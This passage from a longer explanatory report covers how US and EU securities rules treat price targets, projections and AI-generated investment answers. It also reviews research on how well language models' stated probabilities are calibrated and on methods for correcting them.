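Turning the chart into a score is harder. At the pace of revision in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, an analyst would issue about 40 targets in three years and change the figure about 15 times. The reader would have to work out when each target fell due and how to treat those the analyst replaced early. Each chart also covers a single share, so finding an analyst's overall hit rate means collecting the charts for every company the analyst covers. When a firm stops covering a company, it must publish a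 final report, but no later report updates the chart. If firms tend to drop companies that are doing badly, the charts in current reports will make their analysts look better than they were.

Rule 2241 comes closest to requiring a score in its provision on analysts' pay. At least once a year, a committee at the firm must review the pay of each analyst who is primarily responsible for research reports. Among other things, it must consider, where applicable, the correlation between the analyst's recommendations and the performance of the recommended securities. The rule gives no formula, and the firm need not publish the result. The correlation also can't be calculated for an analyst who rates every share "buy", because the recommendation never varies.

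Much of what an AI assistant says would fall outside this rule, even when the assistant belongs to a FINRA member. FINRA defines a research report as a written communication that analyses the shares of individual companies or industries and contains enough information to support an investment decision. The definition excludes communications that go to fewer than 15 people, so a private answer to one client doesn't count. It also excludes communications that only discuss broad indices or recommend holding more or less of a sector, so the answer about bank funds probably doesn't count either.

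If a broker had an AI model write a report on one bank and sent it to all its customers, it would probably count as a research report. A harder case is an assistant that gives 10,000 customers nearly the same analysis of that bank, one at a time. The rule excludes "any communication distributed to fewer than 15 persons", but has no test for when similar answers count as one communication. On a literal reading, each chat is separate, so a firm could reach as many people as a research report does without having to include a chart.

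### Recommendations in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) covers investment recommendations under the EU's market abuse law and requires much of the information an auditor would want. Under Article 3, anyone who produces a recommendation must separate facts from opinions and estimates, label every forecast and price target as such, state the main assumptions, and show the date and time they finished the recommendation.

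Article 4 adds duties for investment firms, banks, independent analysts, people whose main business is producing recommendations, and others who present themselves as experts. They must explain what "buy", "sell" or "hold" means and how long the investment should last. They must give the date and time of any price they mention. If the recommendation differs from one they published in the previous twelve months, they must state what has changed. They must also summarise the valuation method and include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

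Suppose an analyst expects a bank to earn €5 a share and thinks investors will pay eight times earnings, which gives a target of €40. If the bank earns only €4.50, the same method gives €36. If it earns €5 but investors pay seven times earnings, the target is €35. The client can see how much each assumption matters but still doesn't know how likely the bank is to earn €4.50, so this analysis can't replace a probability or a prediction interval.

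The same article requires a list of every recommendation that the producer has published on any instrument during the past twelve months. Each entry gives:

- the date and the names of the people involved
- the price target and the market price at the time
- the direction of the recommendation
- the period for which the target or recommendation is valid

This list is more useful for scoring than the American chart, because it covers all the producer's recommendations in one place and includes a validity period. But it covers too short a time. Suppose an analyst publishes a twelve-month target of €46 on 10 March 2026, when the share costs €40. The list includes the target until March 2027, and the producer can drop it just as it falls due. The list doesn't have to include outcomes, so anyone who wants to score the targets has to save the old lists and look up the later prices. A validity period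 also doesn't specify whether the share must be at €46 on the last day or only reach it at some point before then.

Of the items in the record for the two bank funds, the regulation covers the time of issue, the starting price, the duration, the sources and any changes to earlier recommendations. It doesn't require the producer to state whether returns include dividends, which currency applies, what happens in a tie, when a forecast is void, or how often similar outcomes happened in the past. A regulator can ask the producer to substantiate a recommendation, which helps the regulator check the reasoning but doesn't supply a condition for deciding whether the forecast came true.

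The EU's consolidated text of the regulation lists one correction, published in April 2017, and no amendments. When the UK left the EU, it copied the regulation into domestic law and made the FCA responsible for later changes to the UK version, so the two versions can diverge.

#### Does an AI's answer count as a recommendation?

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines an investment recommendation as information that explicitly or implicitly suggests an investment strategy and is intended by its producer for distribution channels or the public. This includes opinions on a security's future price, so the legal term covers some statements that people would ordinarily call conjectures. For example, "This bank's shares are worth €46", published on a website when they cost €40, can count as a recommendation even without the word "buy".

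A personal answer in a private chat probably falls outside the definition, because nobody intends it for the public. If it is a personal recommendation from an investment firm, the MiFID II suitability rules would apply instead. An AI-written list of "ten shares to watch" on a broker's website would be much more likely to count, and the broker would be its producer. Using a language model doesn't appear to exempt a text from the regulation, since the definition depends on who produces the text, what it proposes and whom it is for. Some of the duties are hard to apply to AI-written text, though. For example, the producer must name everyone involved in producing the recommendation and give their job titles, but it isn't obvious whom to name when a model wrote the text and an employee only approved it.

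Assistants also pass on other people's research. If a firm publishes a summary of another firm's recommendation, Article 9 requires it to label the summary as such, identify the original clearly and make sure the summary isn't misleading. Article 10 covers recommendations that someone has substantially altered, and requires a detailed account of the changes. An AI summary that turns "could reach €46 if rates stay high" into "target €46" drops a condition and might mislead. A client would have trouble scoring the original analyst from it, because the analyst never made the unconditional forecast.

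### Projections in adviser advertising

A projection, in the sense of these rules, is an estimate of an investment's future performance. The SEC's Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, lets registered investment advisers use projections in advertisements. It places them under "hypothetical performance", together with targeted returns, which are the returns that a strategy aims for. The adviser must:

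- adopt procedures to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely financial situation and aims of the intended audience
- give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions
- give enough information about the risks and limits of using such figures to make decisions

The adviser can meet the first condition by grouping investors into types. Savage points out that the SEC chose the word "likely" to make clear that an adviser does not need to know each recipient's actual circumstances. Suitability requires a much closer link to the client.

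The Marketing Rule also applies only to advertisements, which are broadly messages offering advisory services. It excludes hypothetical performance that an adviser provides in response to a client's unsolicited request. So if a client asks an adviser's assistant what a fund might return next year, the answer may fall outside the rule, although the adviser still has a fiduciary duty and must not mislead the client. The rule could apply if the assistant volunteers the same figure while offering a new service.

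The EU has more detailed rules for performance forecasts that investment firms give to clients. Article 44 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires reasonable assumptions backed by objective data, scenarios for good and bad market conditions, and a prominent warning that forecasts are not a reliable guide to future performance. If the figures are gross, the firm must disclose the effect of fees. It may not base a forecast on simulated past performance, such as a test of how a new strategy would have done in earlier years. The scenarios show a client that losses are possible, but the firm doesn't have to say how likely each scenario is.

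### FINRA's long ban and its new exception

FINRA has been much stricter with brokers. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Proposes to Permit Performance Projections and Targeted Returns* quotes the part of Rule 2210 that forbids communications to "predict or project performance" or "imply that past performance will recur". The ban has exempted illustrations of mathematical principles (such as compound interest), certain investment analysis tools, and price targets in research reports. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, calls the result an oddity. An analyst could publish the view that a share is worth $140, but most broker communications could not say that a fund's strategy aimed to earn 8% a year.

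FINRA first suggested a change in 2017 (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). A 2023 version would have let brokers give projections to certain sophisticated investors. SEC staff approved it in July 2024, but the commission suspended the approval a few days later to review it. FINRA filed a broader version in February 2026, and the SEC approved it, as amended, on 15 October. The approval order is number 34-106675 in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. According to FINRA's *Notices*, the exception takes effect on 1 February 2027, so the old ban still applies in December 2026.

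The exception lets brokers project the performance of a security, a portfolio or a strategy, or state a targeted return. Its conditions closely follow those of the Marketing Rule. A broker must have procedures to make the communication relevant to its intended audience, and must explain the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. But Almazora reports that the SEC said disclosures that satisfy the Marketing Rule will not automatically satisfy Rule 2210, which has its own standards for fairness and balance.

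#### What changed in June

Two requirements in the February text would have helped someone check a projection. Brokers would have needed a reasonable basis for the criteria and assumptions, and written records to support them. They would also have had to disclose whether the figure was net of expected fees and why actual performance might differ. On 30 June FINRA removed this express wording and added a duty to keep records about the source of any projection or targeted return.

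Savage argues that the basis requirement was unnecessary because Rule 2210 already requires a "sound basis for evaluating the facts" and forbids exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts. FINRA could not think of a case where a projection without a reasonable basis would comply. It removed the wording on fees and differences because the general standards may require other disclosures in a particular case, so that wording might have been too narrow.

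The amendment reduces the evidence that a broker is expressly required to keep, though if FINRA is right, it doesn't legalise any baseless projection. An auditor can repeat a calculation from a record of the assumptions and the support for them, but a record of the source may only show which fund manager supplied the figure and when. If a language model wrote the figure, the source might be only the model's name and version, which wouldn't explain why it wrote 8% and not 5%. Gayed reports that the SEC answered this criticism by saying that the general standards and the new records together effectively require a firm to substantiate its figures. A cautious firm will therefore probably keep the supporting records anyway.

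Whether a target is stated before or after fees also affects how it is scored. Suppose a strategy has a target of 7% a year, earns 8% before fees and charges 1.5%. The client gets 6.5%, so the strategy has met a gross target but missed a net one. Over ten years, €10,000 grows to about €21,600 at 8% and about €18,800 at 6.5%. Gayed would have kept the specific disclosure requirement because gross and net targets are "different promises". The general standards may lead to the same disclosure in most cases, but a specific requirement would have been easier to check.

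Fund companies welcomed the change, and their trade association, the Investment Company Institute, urged prompt adoption in its letter *Notice of Partial Amendment No. 1 to Proposed Rule Change* (2026). PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that investors often rely heavily on projections even though these can be very uncertain and complex.

#### Who may receive a projection

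The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, could not support the change without tighter limits for retail investors, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. NASAA asked that brokers' procedures ensure that retail recipients have the expertise and resources to understand projections, and that brokers give retail investors projections only as part of a recommendation. Reg BI would then apply, and the broker would have to consider the particular customer.

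Savage replied that Reg BI already protects retail customers when a broker makes a recommendation, and that Rule 2210's standards protect them when it doesn't. FINRA intends projections only for investors who can analyse them independently and understand their limits. Brokers generally could not include projections in messages to a mass audience, because they could not form an expectation about that audience's finances or aims.

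NASAA has a point about the wording. The rule's condition covers the audience's likely financial situation and investment objectives, while FINRA's stated intention also covers the audience's expertise. A projection could be equally "relevant" to a retired teacher and a retired fund manager with the same savings and aims, even though only the fund manager can judge it. FINRA can apply its stated intention when it supervises firms, but a broker who read only the condition wouldn't find a test of expertise.

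It is unclear whether an AI assistant addresses a mass audience. A broker might offer it to every retail customer, but each answer goes to one person, whose finances the broker may know in detail. The broker can therefore form the expectation that it could not form about the readers of a newspaper advertisement. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded members that its rules already apply to their AI-generated communications, but this doesn't settle who the "intended audience" of a chatbot is. A cautious broker would at least restrict projections to customers for whom it has a current profile.

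#### Would the bank-fund conjecture be a projection?

"There is a 57% chance that fund A will return more than fund B" probably counts as predicting performance, although it gives no expected return. The interval for the difference between the funds' returns is more clearly a prediction. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a FINRA broker's AI assistant would therefore need an existing exception to give a client either statement.

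An assistant might be able to state probabilities under the exception for investment analysis tools. ThinkAdvisor's *New FINRA Plan Allows BDs to Market Performance Projections* (2026) reports that FINRA counts tools for calculating the probability of an investment outcome among the projections it already allows. Rule 2214 describes these as interactive tools that use simulations and statistical analyses to show how likely various outcomes are. The firm must explain the method, its limitations and key assumptions, and warn that the results are hypothetical. The Marketing Rule has a similar exemption. An assistant that simulates the two funds and reports the result might qualify. It would have more difficulty if it just wrote "57%" in a sentence, because it would have no simulation or statistical analysis to explain.

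A "no view" answer that cites a base rate also needs care. "In the past, fund A has returned more in 52% of six-month periods" is a factual claim about history, but offering 52% as the probability for the next six months may imply that past performance will recur. A broker could reduce this problem by stating the period the figure covers, explaining that the future may differ, and not suggesting that 52% is a reason to buy. This would also make the base rate more useful to the client.

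Rule 2210 may change again. FINRA (2026) asked in July for comments on a wider revision, which would include a different standard for communications that contain recommendations.

### The rules side by side

The table shows what each rule expressly requires. A "no" doesn't mean the rule forbids the item, and a firm's general duty not to mislead may require it in a particular case.

| Rule | Horizon | Benchmark | Probability | Basis | Published history |
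|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reg BI | Only the client's investment horizon | No | No | Reasonable basis for the recommendation | No |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Only the client's investment horizon | No | No | Reasonable basis for suitability | No |
| MiFID II Article 25 and Regulation 2017/565 | Only the client's investment term | No | No, but good and bad scenarios for forecasts of performance | Suitability assessment; reasonable assumptions and objective data for forecasts | No |
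| FINRA Rule 2241 | Yes for ratings; not expressly for price targets | If a rating uses one | No | Reasonable basis, valuation method and risks | Chart of ratings, targets and prices for up to three years |
| EU Regulation 2016/958 | Duration and validity period | No | No, but a sensitivity analysis | Assumptions, method and sources; substantiation for the regulator | List of recommendations for the past 12 months |
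| SEC Marketing Rule | Not expressly | Not for projections | No | Criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations | None for forecasts |
| FINRA Rule 2210, from 1 February 2027 | Not expressly | No | No | Sound basis; criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations; record of the source | None for forecasts |

Depending on the rule, a firm has to describe risks, vary its assumptions or show a bad scenario, but it doesn't have to say how likely the bad result is. An adviser could comply fully and still leave the client unable to tell a 5% risk from a 40% one. Investment analysis tools may show probabilities, but brokers have no duty to offer such tools, and Rule 2214 doesn't require them to check the probabilities against what happened.

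Nobody has to calculate and publish an error rate either, although the American chart and the European list provide some of the data and the pay committee has to look at performance. A firm can publish one voluntarily, within limits. Rule 2210 restricts mentions of profitable past recommendations in retail communications, but it allows a complete list of comparable recommendations covering at least a year, with dates, prices and a warning about the future. The Marketing Rule requires advisers to present past advice in a fair and balanced way. A firm that published a good Brier score for its bank forecasts and left out a bad one for its currency forecasts would risk breaking these rules. The risk would be much lower if it published every resolved conjecture.

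### Does a precise probability raise or lower a firm's legal risk?

I think vague wording protects a firm less than its lawyers might assume. They might prefer "bank shares look set to do well" to "there is a 57% chance", since nobody can prove the first sentence wrong. But a regulator can object to that sentence on the day the firm publishes it if it is unbalanced or has no sound basis, whether or not the forecast turns out to be right. A client who lost money can also argue that it sounded like near-certainty.

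For a single forecast, a precise probability probably lowers the firm's risk. A client who was told that fund A had a 43% chance of doing no better can't easily claim that the firm promised success. If the firm also recorded its reasons, the base rate and the information cut-off, it can show that it had a reasonable basis at the time. If the advice was unsuitable, the number doesn't help and can make matters worse. An assistant that tells the client with the tax bill that there is a one-in-four chance of losing more than 5%, and still recommends investing all the savings, has left a record that it had identified the danger.

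A number can also mislead by suggesting more analysis than the firm has done. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company selling shares can be liable for a sincere opinion if it omits facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission misleads investors. The case concerned a company's registration statement, not a broker's advice, but similar reasoning could apply. A reasonable client may assume that "57%" comes from data or a tested method. If a language model produced the figure without either, and the firm doesn't say so, it might mislead the client more than "slightly more likely than not" would.

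The greatest new risk comes from the accumulated record. Suppose an assistant has given 200 separate conjectures a probability of 70%, and only 80 have come true, which suggests poor calibration. Nobody would have this evidence if the conjectures had been worded vaguely. Rule 2210 forbids a firm to publish statements that it knows, or has reason to know, are misleading. Once the firm has seen this record, it would struggle to justify giving the next client an unadjusted 70%.

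If an assistant gives 10,000 clients the same conjecture about fund A, with a 43% chance of failure, it will succeed or fail for all of them together. A firm could therefore face thousands of complaints about one forecast, all citing the same recorded number. The record would show just as clearly that the assistant had told every client about the 43% chance.

Past enforcement suggests that regulators look at procedures at least as much as at outcomes. Almazora notes that in 2024 the SEC fined five advisory firms for advertising hypothetical performance without adopting the required audience policies. A firm could break this rule even if its projections were accurate.

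On balance, stating precise probabilities seems likely to reduce a firm's risk from honest forecasts that fail, and to increase the risk for firms that invent numbers or ignore a poor record. This is reasonable for clients, but it gives a firm with an untested assistant a reason to stay vague. None of the rules in the table protects such a firm in return for stating probabilities and publishing how they turned out.

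## Does a probability stated by a language model mean what it says?

A language model writes "57%" as it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing how likely each possible next token is and then picking one. It can do this without counting past cases or simulating two funds. The 57% may still be well calibrated if training has tied such numbers to how often similar claims come true, but only comparing such numbers with outcomes can show that.

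In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as agreement between a model's description of its answers and the answers it gives. They argue that ordinary training doesn't enforce this agreement, because it judges each answer separately and the agreement can be seen only across many answers.

### Four ways to obtain a probability

The simplest method is to ask the model to write a probability in its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. It works with any chatbot and is the only one of the four methods that a client can use without technical help.

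A developer can also estimate a probability from the model's token probabilities. The developer asks the model whether fund A will return more than fund B and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". If the model computes a probability of 0.42 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "No", the estimate is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28), or 60%. Many companies that sell access to a model don't reveal these token probabilities.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If seven of ten answers favour fund A, the estimate is 70%. But agreement depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, varied this setting for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the share of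 answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. An agreement rate can therefore be read as a probability only after somebody has checked it against outcomes at a fixed temperature.

The fourth method uses a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Researchers collect answers to questions whose outcomes are already known, record the activations from one layer of the model, and condense them into a short list of numbers. They fit weights to these numbers so that the weighted sum predicts whether an answer is right. This doesn't change the model. Building a probe requires access to the activations, so a bank that rents a model from another company usually can't build one.

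These methods can measure either the probability of an event or the probability that the model's answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, either can be converted into the other, since 70% confidence in "no" is a 30% probability of "yes". On an open question, such as which of twenty bank funds will do best, 40% confidence in one fund doesn't give a probability for each of the other nineteen.

Research on these methods began with questions that already had answers. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) traces the history. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty, using its success rate on each type of question as the target. That year, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, and measured the probability the models gave to the token "True". Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that asking a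 model for its confidence level could give well-calibrated numbers, but Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that such numbers were too high. Dai and colleagues point out that a perfect system would answer a mathematical problem with 100% confidence. No system could forecast next June's bank share prices with that confidence, because part of the uncertainty lies in the event itself.

### Reading a reliability diagram

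A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with results. Sarfati and colleagues drew one from 3,020 answers that Eternis-Forecaster 8B gave to 302 open questions about the news. The model also stated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plotted one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal.

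Stated probabilities below 0.5 were close to the share of answers that were right, but those above 0.5 were much too high. Answers stated at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time, and answers stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. The stated probabilities were still informative, because answers at 0.93 were right much more often than answers at 0.75.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by how many forecasts each bin holds:

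ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an assistant makes 200 conjectures (the figures are invented):

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Came true | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 (58%) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 60 | 33 (55%) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

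The ECE is 0.11, so the stated probabilities were off by 11 percentage points on average. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the assistant was overconfident or too cautious. It also depends on where the bins begin and end, and a bin with few forecasts can show a large gap by chance. An assistant can also reach an ECE of zero by always stating the base rate.

The probabilities stated by Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093. A probe on the same model had an ECE of 0.044, and its probabilities were close to the observed accuracy across the whole range. The probe improved calibration but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under either method, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

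The same approach worked on two general models, whose stated probabilities were much worse. The ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. But when Sarfati and colleagues tested the Eternis-Forecaster probe on questions drawn from Al Jazeera, its error rose to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for the stated probabilities, so a probe needs to be checked again on each new kind of question.

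#### The explanation beside the number

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a probability, so a client may assume that the reasoning produced the number. Sarfati and colleagues tested this assumption on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family, by forcing it to answer immediately. Its stated confidence was almost the same as when it reasoned first, and on 67% of the test questions it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

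In another experiment, on the 8B model, they removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases the removal moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. If a firm keeps only the model's explanation as support for "57%", the explanation may leave out the evidence that moved the number, which matters for the legal requirement of a reasonable basis.

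### Two tests of well-known models

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. He tested five models whose training data ended by 1 October 2025 on 300 questions drawn at random from those that resolved after that date. He gave each model the question and its resolution criteria but no recent news, and told it to answer yes or no, to state its confidence that the answer was "yes" as a number from 0 to 100, and to be calibrated.

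| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong when above 90% confident | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.297 |

The last column almost certainly overstates the problem for every model except Claude. GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so Nel's method scored a "no" at 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". Only one of GPT-5.2's 300 numbers was below 50. If they were all probabilities of "yes", they would have favored the correct outcome on about 40% of the questions, but its written answers were right on 65.3%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch between numbers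 and written answers, to a smaller degree.

Nel reports that extended reasoning made calibration worse, and that only Claude beat a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%. Both conclusions are doubtful because they depend on reading every number as a probability of "yes".

The columns for average confidence and for errors above 90% don't have this problem, because they count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". They still show overconfidence in all five models. The gap between average confidence and accuracy runs from 4.5 percentage points for Claude to 16 for Qwen. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when more than 90% confident. The sample is weak evidence about investing, since only eight questions concerned finance and four economics.

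ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They divided the questions equally among spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. The models were:

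- GPT-5 at high, standard and low reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano
- Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.5 and 4
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash

Guessing at random and stating 25% each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. More reasoning broadly helped GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

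ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the models with the lowest Brier scores the best calibrated, but the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its confidence in all four categories and still shared first place. The test also contains no forecasts, and a model that can recognise a hard sum may not recognise an unpredictable market.

Overconfidence isn't universal either. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts of football matches from seven model versions. Averaged across the seven, the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win broadly matched how often each result occurred. The study also asked each model for an overall confidence rating, which wasn't a probability but was useful for ranking the forecasts. The result that the model thought most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest ratings, compared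 with 73.1% in the group with the highest.

### Correcting the number afterwards

If a model's errors follow a pattern, a firm can correct its numbers without changing the model. The standard tool is Platt scaling, which passes every stated probability p through one formula:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·p + B))

The firm finds the A and B that would have given the best score on forecasts that have already resolved, then applies those values to every new forecast. Suppose A = 4 and B = −2.4. For a stated 90%, A·p + B is 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, and the formula gives 77%. A stated 70% becomes 60%, and a stated 60% becomes 50%.

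The 57% for the bank fund would become 47%, so the assistant could no longer tell the client that fund A was more likely than not to do better. It would also have to revise the prediction interval of −9 to +12 percentage points, which is consistent with 57% but not with 47%.

Dai and colleagues tested this and other remedies on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market. They fitted the Platt formula to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. They then tried the remedies on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows their results for one model, Qwen3-32B:

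| Method | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Average of ten answers | 0.143 | 0.097 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Further training with a scoring reward | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

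Platt scaling improved forecasts on new questions from the same platforms but worsened them on Kalshi, where the corrected forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A fixed formula carries over whatever was typical of the old questions. If most of those resolved "no", it may lower probabilities in general, which will make forecasts less accurate where "yes" is more common. For an investment assistant, a correction fitted to company announcements might fail on fund returns, and one fitted in a rising market might fail in a falling one. The correction would also need to be refitted for each new version of the model.

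Platt scaling also can't improve the order of the forecasts. As long as A is positive, the correction leaves conjectures ranked from most to least probable as they were before. If the assistant can't tell good bank funds from bad ones, the best the formula can do is move all the assistant's probabilities towards the base rate.

#### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

The calibrator that Dai and colleagues built is a second, small language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It receives the text of the question as well as the first model's probability, so it can correct a probability of 70% differently for a question about an election than for one about a company's profits.

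It outputs a spread of possible probabilities, described by Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of the spread is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. An assistant could report the first as a fairly firm 60% and the second as a rough 60%.

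The calibrator can't learn this width from a single outcome, because both curves get the same score whatever happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts of the same event, using 7,824 resolved questions. Forecasts with wider spreads had larger errors. The first model's own confidence ratings were a much noisier signal of error.

The calibrator was the only remedy in the table that helped on Kalshi. It works with a closed commercial model because it needs only the probability that the model writes. To train it, a firm would have to gather thousands of resolved questions, and few questions about particular funds attract a crowd of human forecasters. The firm could train it on outcomes alone with little loss of accuracy. Without the human forecasts, the calibrator scored 0.135 instead of 0.133 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, but there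 was no good evidence for the width.

### Averaging several answers

A model that answers the same question three times may state 50%, 70% and 90%. Averaging them gives 70%, and the Brier score of an average is never worse than the average of the separate scores. If the event happens, the three answers score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, or 0.117 on average, while 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, or 0.517 on average, while 70% scores 0.49. The improvement is 0.027 either way, which is the variance of the three answers.

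The formula also shows that averaging removes only the disagreement among the answers. If a model states 90% three times when it should state 70%, the average is still 90%. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten answers from Qwen3-32B improved the Brier score about as much as Platt scaling did, but left most of the calibration error. For Claude Sonnet 4, averaging three answers reduced the ECE only from 0.104 to 0.100.

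Averaging different systems can cancel more of their errors if the systems are good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus. The team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

### Training with a score as the reward

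A developer can instead train the model itself to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of answer more common. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, it gives a confident error and a cautious one the same treatment. One common remedy subtracts a Brier penalty:

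reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The reward is 0.99 for a right answer at 0.9 confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 0.9, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 0.1. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance that the answer is right.

In practice the model may never reach that value. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before such training. All three repeatedly stated a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of their answers had a confidence below 0.5. Wang and colleagues call this starting pattern the confidence prior.

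Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries. The training push towards a value is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is how often the model writes that value, uᵢ is the average reward it gets, and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose answers of some kind are right 60% of the time, and the model gives them a confidence of 0.95 in 99.5% of cases and 0.60 in the other 0.5%. The value 0.60 gets a higher average reward, but the push towards it is about 50 times weaker than if the model wrote the two values equally often.

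When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its ECE fell, but it became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It had shifted between a few confidence values it often used until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of maths problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

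Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of values before reinforcement learning begins. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result. If 60% of the answers are right, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The targets still average 0.6.
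3. The developers select equal numbers of answers for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. They train the model to write these targets for all the selected answers, but to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

With this preparation, the same reinforcement learning gave an ECE of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on general questions, which were unlike those in training. The improvement is large, but an average error of 18 percentage points on general questions would still mislead a client.

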